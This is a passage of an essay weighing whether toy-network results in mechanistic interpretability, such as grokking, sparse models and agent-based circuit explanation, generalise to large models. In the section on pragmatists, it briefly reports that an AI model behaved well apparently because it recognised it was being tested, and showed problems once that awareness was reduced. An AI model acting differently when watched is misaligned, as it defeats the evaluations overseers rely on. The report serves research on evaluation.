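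Nanda and colleagues also trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, a task with ten billion possible pairs. The loss on each of the six tokens in the answer fell suddenly in a separate step, and all but one of these drops showed up as a bump in the overall loss curve. Sharp, separate steps in learning therefore do not depend on having a small set of possible inputs. However, the paper's appendix on this experiment reports only the loss and does not identify the algorithm the network learned.

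### One task to a network

A network that only adds can use all its neurons for adding, which Nanda and colleagues gave as a limitation of their own work. In a model that does thousands of tasks, circuits may share neurons, interfere with each other or take over when one of them fails. This last behavior, called self-repair, makes ablation unreliable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists it among the obstacles to reverse-engineering large models, along with features spread over several layers.

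Even the addition network contains several circuits, which gives defenders some support. It uses five frequencies in parallel, mostly in separate groups of neurons, and for part of its training it also stores memorised answers. But the five frequencies all contribute to one answer, so they share the network only in a mild sense. Llama is better support because it uses one addition mechanism for numbers, months and hours, and this sharing makes the description of the model shorter.

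Of all the objections, this one has had the least direct testing relative to its importance. The obvious experiment is to train one network on several tasks with known solutions, such as modular addition, shuffles and brackets, then make the network narrower or add tasks and see whether each known circuit still passes both ablation checks. Méloux and colleagues did a small version with logic gates. Adding gates, up to four, reduced the number of competing explanations, which is mildly encouraging. But they did not check whether the circuit from a one-task network reappeared in a network trained on several tasks.

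### Forty thousand passes over the same examples

The modulo-113 network was trained on each pair 40,000 times, with strong weight decay. Language models are trained on most of their text far fewer times. If the readable solution appears only after so much repetition and strong weight decay, language models may not learn anything comparable.

Repeating the training examples is unnecessary. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on random sequences that each contained a repeated stretch, and gave it new sequences at every step. The network formed induction heads without first memorising anything, and its performance improved suddenly as it did so. Grokking appeared only when they restricted training to 512 examples.

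Regularisation, the general name for restraints such as weight decay, matters more. The same paper tried two others on modular addition. One was dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's values at each training step. The other was an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and so favours having few of them. Networks with the L1 penalty never grokked. Those with dropout did, but the addition formula fitted them less well:

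| Training | Key frequencies | Variation in logits explained |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, main network | 5 | 95% |
| Dropout of 50%, three networks | 5 to 7 | 86–89% |
| Dropout of 20%, three networks | 8 or 9 | 71–74% |

All of these networks got at least about 99.6% of unseen pairs right, so changing the restraint barely affected accuracy but made the one-line description noticeably worse. Nanda and colleagues guess that weight decay and dropout favor spreading computation over many neurons, which the wave method requires, while the L1 penalty discourages it.

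If that guess is right, stronger regularisation won't always make a network more readable. Pressure towards few weights prevented the readable solution here, yet Gao, Rajaram and colleagues made language models more readable by forcing most weights to zero. The missing experiment would vary the kind and strength of regularisation across many tasks and measure how well an explanation fits each time. McCracken and colleagues did part of this with a grid of training settings, but only for modular addition.

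### Tasks that researchers expected to understand

In a 2023 series of critiques, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper complained of unproductive work on toy problems. Casper objected to the choice of tasks, but did not think the explanations were wrong and considered the evidence on modular addition thorough. Researchers seldom explained why they had picked their tasks, so a reader could not rule out that they had tried several and written up the ones that worked. The tasks also had simple solutions, which made the mechanism easy to guess. Casper considered guessing the mechanism the hard part of the work, and it will be harder on the problems people use neural networks for, where nobody can write down a solution.

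Casper also set two challenges. Each supplied a trained network but kept secret the function that had produced its training labels. Readers had to recover the function and explain how the network worked. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first, which used an image network. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, they explained how the second network, a transformer, assigned its labels, but they did not find the original function. They argued that finding it would be intractable because the network had never learned it. Casper accepted this and marked the challenge as solved with an asterisk, according to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2*.

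Two networks are far too few to estimate a rate, but the second shows that gradient descent can find something other than the rule behind the data. The solvers did not know that rule, so they had to describe what the network did. If they had known it, they might well have looked for traces of it instead.

Bau Lab runs a regular exercise of this kind, *Mech Interp Puzzles*. It releases small trained networks, such as one that counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten, and asks the public to work out the algorithm. Solvers know the task this time, but someone still picks tasks that make good puzzles. A fairer approach would be to generate tasks at random, for instance by sampling short programs, then train networks on all of them and report every result. That would still cover only tasks with short programs, so it could not address Casper's point about problems that have none.

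### The labour, and whether AI agents remove it

Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took significant manual effort and that larger models would need automated methods. How the labour grows matters because, if every new network takes an expert months to explain, researchers will only ever explain a handful.

Some of the labour was needed only once. Chughtai worked out one shuffle network by hand and then automated the process for many more. But automation can hide gaps in the original analysis. The later networks all passed checks built on the first account, which Wu and colleagues found to be incomplete when they tried to prove something from it.

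AI agents could propose mechanisms, the step that Casper considered hard. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested this on 84 small transformers. Each network's circuit was known because its makers had compiled a short program into weights, then retrained the network so that the weights looked natural but the circuit survived. The agent received the circuit's location and some inputs and outputs. For each part of the circuit, it made observations, proposed a role, and tested the proposal by changing the network's activations, trying another proposal if the test failed. Finally, it labelled each part with one of five roles, described what the part did, and said what task the network performed.

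| Model behind the agent | Roles right | Description score (0 to 1) | Tasks identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The scores for identifying roles are less impressive than they look, since an agent that always gave the most common role would be right 44% of the time. The circuits were also tiny, averaging about two parts each. The stronger models usually made a sensible first guess, but then wrote incomplete tests or code that failed to run. Khan and colleagues conclude that reliable validation is the main obstacle. Human researchers also went wrong at validation with the shuffle networks.

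The agents also did reasonably well on a natural circuit. Other researchers had located ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and the agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of them correctly. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had agents propose competing explanations for single features of Google's Gemma 2 models and design prompts to decide between them. The resulting explanations were better than those written in one attempt.

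These tests provide little evidence about gradient descent, because the 84 networks were readable by construction and the agents did not have to find the circuits. They do weaken the objection from labour, which also affects the other objections. If analysis took less labour, researchers could examine thousands of networks on tasks that nobody had picked for their elegance, and count the failures. A failure would also be stronger evidence that a network is unreadable if many capable agents had tried to explain it than if a few people had spent some weeks on it. But an explanation that runs to thousands of pages, and that only an agent can keep track of, is not a readable algorithm, even if it took little labour to produce.

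### Is deep learning a search for short programs?

Even if most of these objections hold, a good enough theory of why training produces readable algorithms could justify expecting them everywhere. Zach Furman's *Deep Learning as Program Synthesis* (2026) proposes one such theory, that deep learning works because it searches indirectly for simple programs that explain the data. The idealised version of this search is Solomonoff induction, a method of learning that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. It would take infinite computation, but gradient descent may reach similar results by other means.

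Furman uses "program" to mean a solution made of simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. If one piece could take all the inputs, it could be a lookup table.

Part of the argument is mathematical. Approximating an arbitrary smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε takes roughly

ε^(−d/r)

parameters or more, where r measures how smooth the function is. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, ten inputs need about 100,000 parameters, and a hundred inputs need about 10⁵⁰. Image networks take a million inputs and get by with a tiny fraction of that, so the functions they learn cannot be arbitrary. Furman suggests that what sets them apart is that they are built up from parts. In support, there are proofs that deep networks can represent some functions of this kind with few parameters, while shallow ones need exponentially many.

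Furman treats modular addition as a strong existence proof and asks whether it is "the exception or the rule". Furman says interpretability research cannot yet answer this because such clean results are very rare. But failure to find a program does not show that there is none. Researchers who disable single transistors in a games console's processor learn little about how it works, yet the processor certainly runs programs. In Furman's view, strong constraints such as heavy regularisation and shallow design forced the addition network's program into a form that people happen to be able to read. If so, the clean cases are unusually legible, but other networks may also learn programs.

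People built the processor to run programs, but whether neural networks run them is the question at issue, which weakens the analogy. If every failure to find a program counts as a failure of the tools, no result could be evidence against the theory. The argument from parameters is better, but it concerns which functions networks learn, not how they store them. For the skull image that Kumar and colleagues studied, some setting of the same weights gives a tidy solution made of parts, but gradient descent produced a patchwork.

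Furman's programs also need not be readable. A transformer that becomes 16 million lines of code is a program in this sense. If Furman is right, large models contain structure that a person or machine could find, which would be good news for ARC's search for explanations that no person has to understand. But that would not make the models easier to read. In explaining why the addition network is legible, Furman comes close to conceding that heavily regularised toy networks are a poor guide to how legible other networks will be.

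### Pragmatists and optimists

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and advised researchers to begin in settings that resemble future AI systems in important ways. The team's list of such settings leaves out toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, which it considers so artificial that a researcher can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". The team does not rule out good projects on these models, but it wants a convincing account of a project's purpose and an objective task that would show whether it had worked.

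It also argues that a partial understanding is often enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misbehaviour fell to zero, apparently because it recognised the tests. Researchers reduced this awareness by adjusting the model's activations, without having an account of the algorithm involved, and problems then appeared in about 8% of the misbehaviour tests.

One commenter on the post objected that nobody could have predicted the benefits of the most important scientific advances, and that Newton and Darwin could not have named a benefit within ten years. This is a fair defence of basic research, but it doesn't show that toy networks are the right basic research to do. That depends on whether their quirks generalise.

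In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), written in a personal capacity, Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, suggests that researchers who understand small models rigorously may find recurring motifs. They can then use these motifs to make their methods more efficient. They would learn how to understand GPT-2 by fully understanding GPT-1, the small language model that OpenAI released in 2018. A method that cannot scale to the largest models could therefore still be a necessary step toward understanding them.

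Gao measures progress by how much smaller circuits have become. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 Small picks the right name to finish a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the neurons. In the sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons can be enough for behaviour of similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison favours the newer work, because the sparse models were trained to be readable and GPT-2 Small was not.

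Commenters on Gao's post disagreed about where to go next. One wanted to return to one-layer models and understand them completely before moving to two layers and then four. Another thought people could never fully understand a model at any scale that matters, because AI systems take in more of the world's detail than any person can hold. A mathematician asked whether there might be a good explanation for each small region of the data but none for the whole. Keane's account of the 432-parameter network, with its separate matrix for each of 90 pairs of positions, already looks a little like such a set of local explanations.

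Gao doesn't claim that success is likely, and says that full understanding might not be possible. Every existing method still scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of. Gao also reports that even in models trained for readability, randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally far harder to interpret than those in the circuits researchers have isolated.
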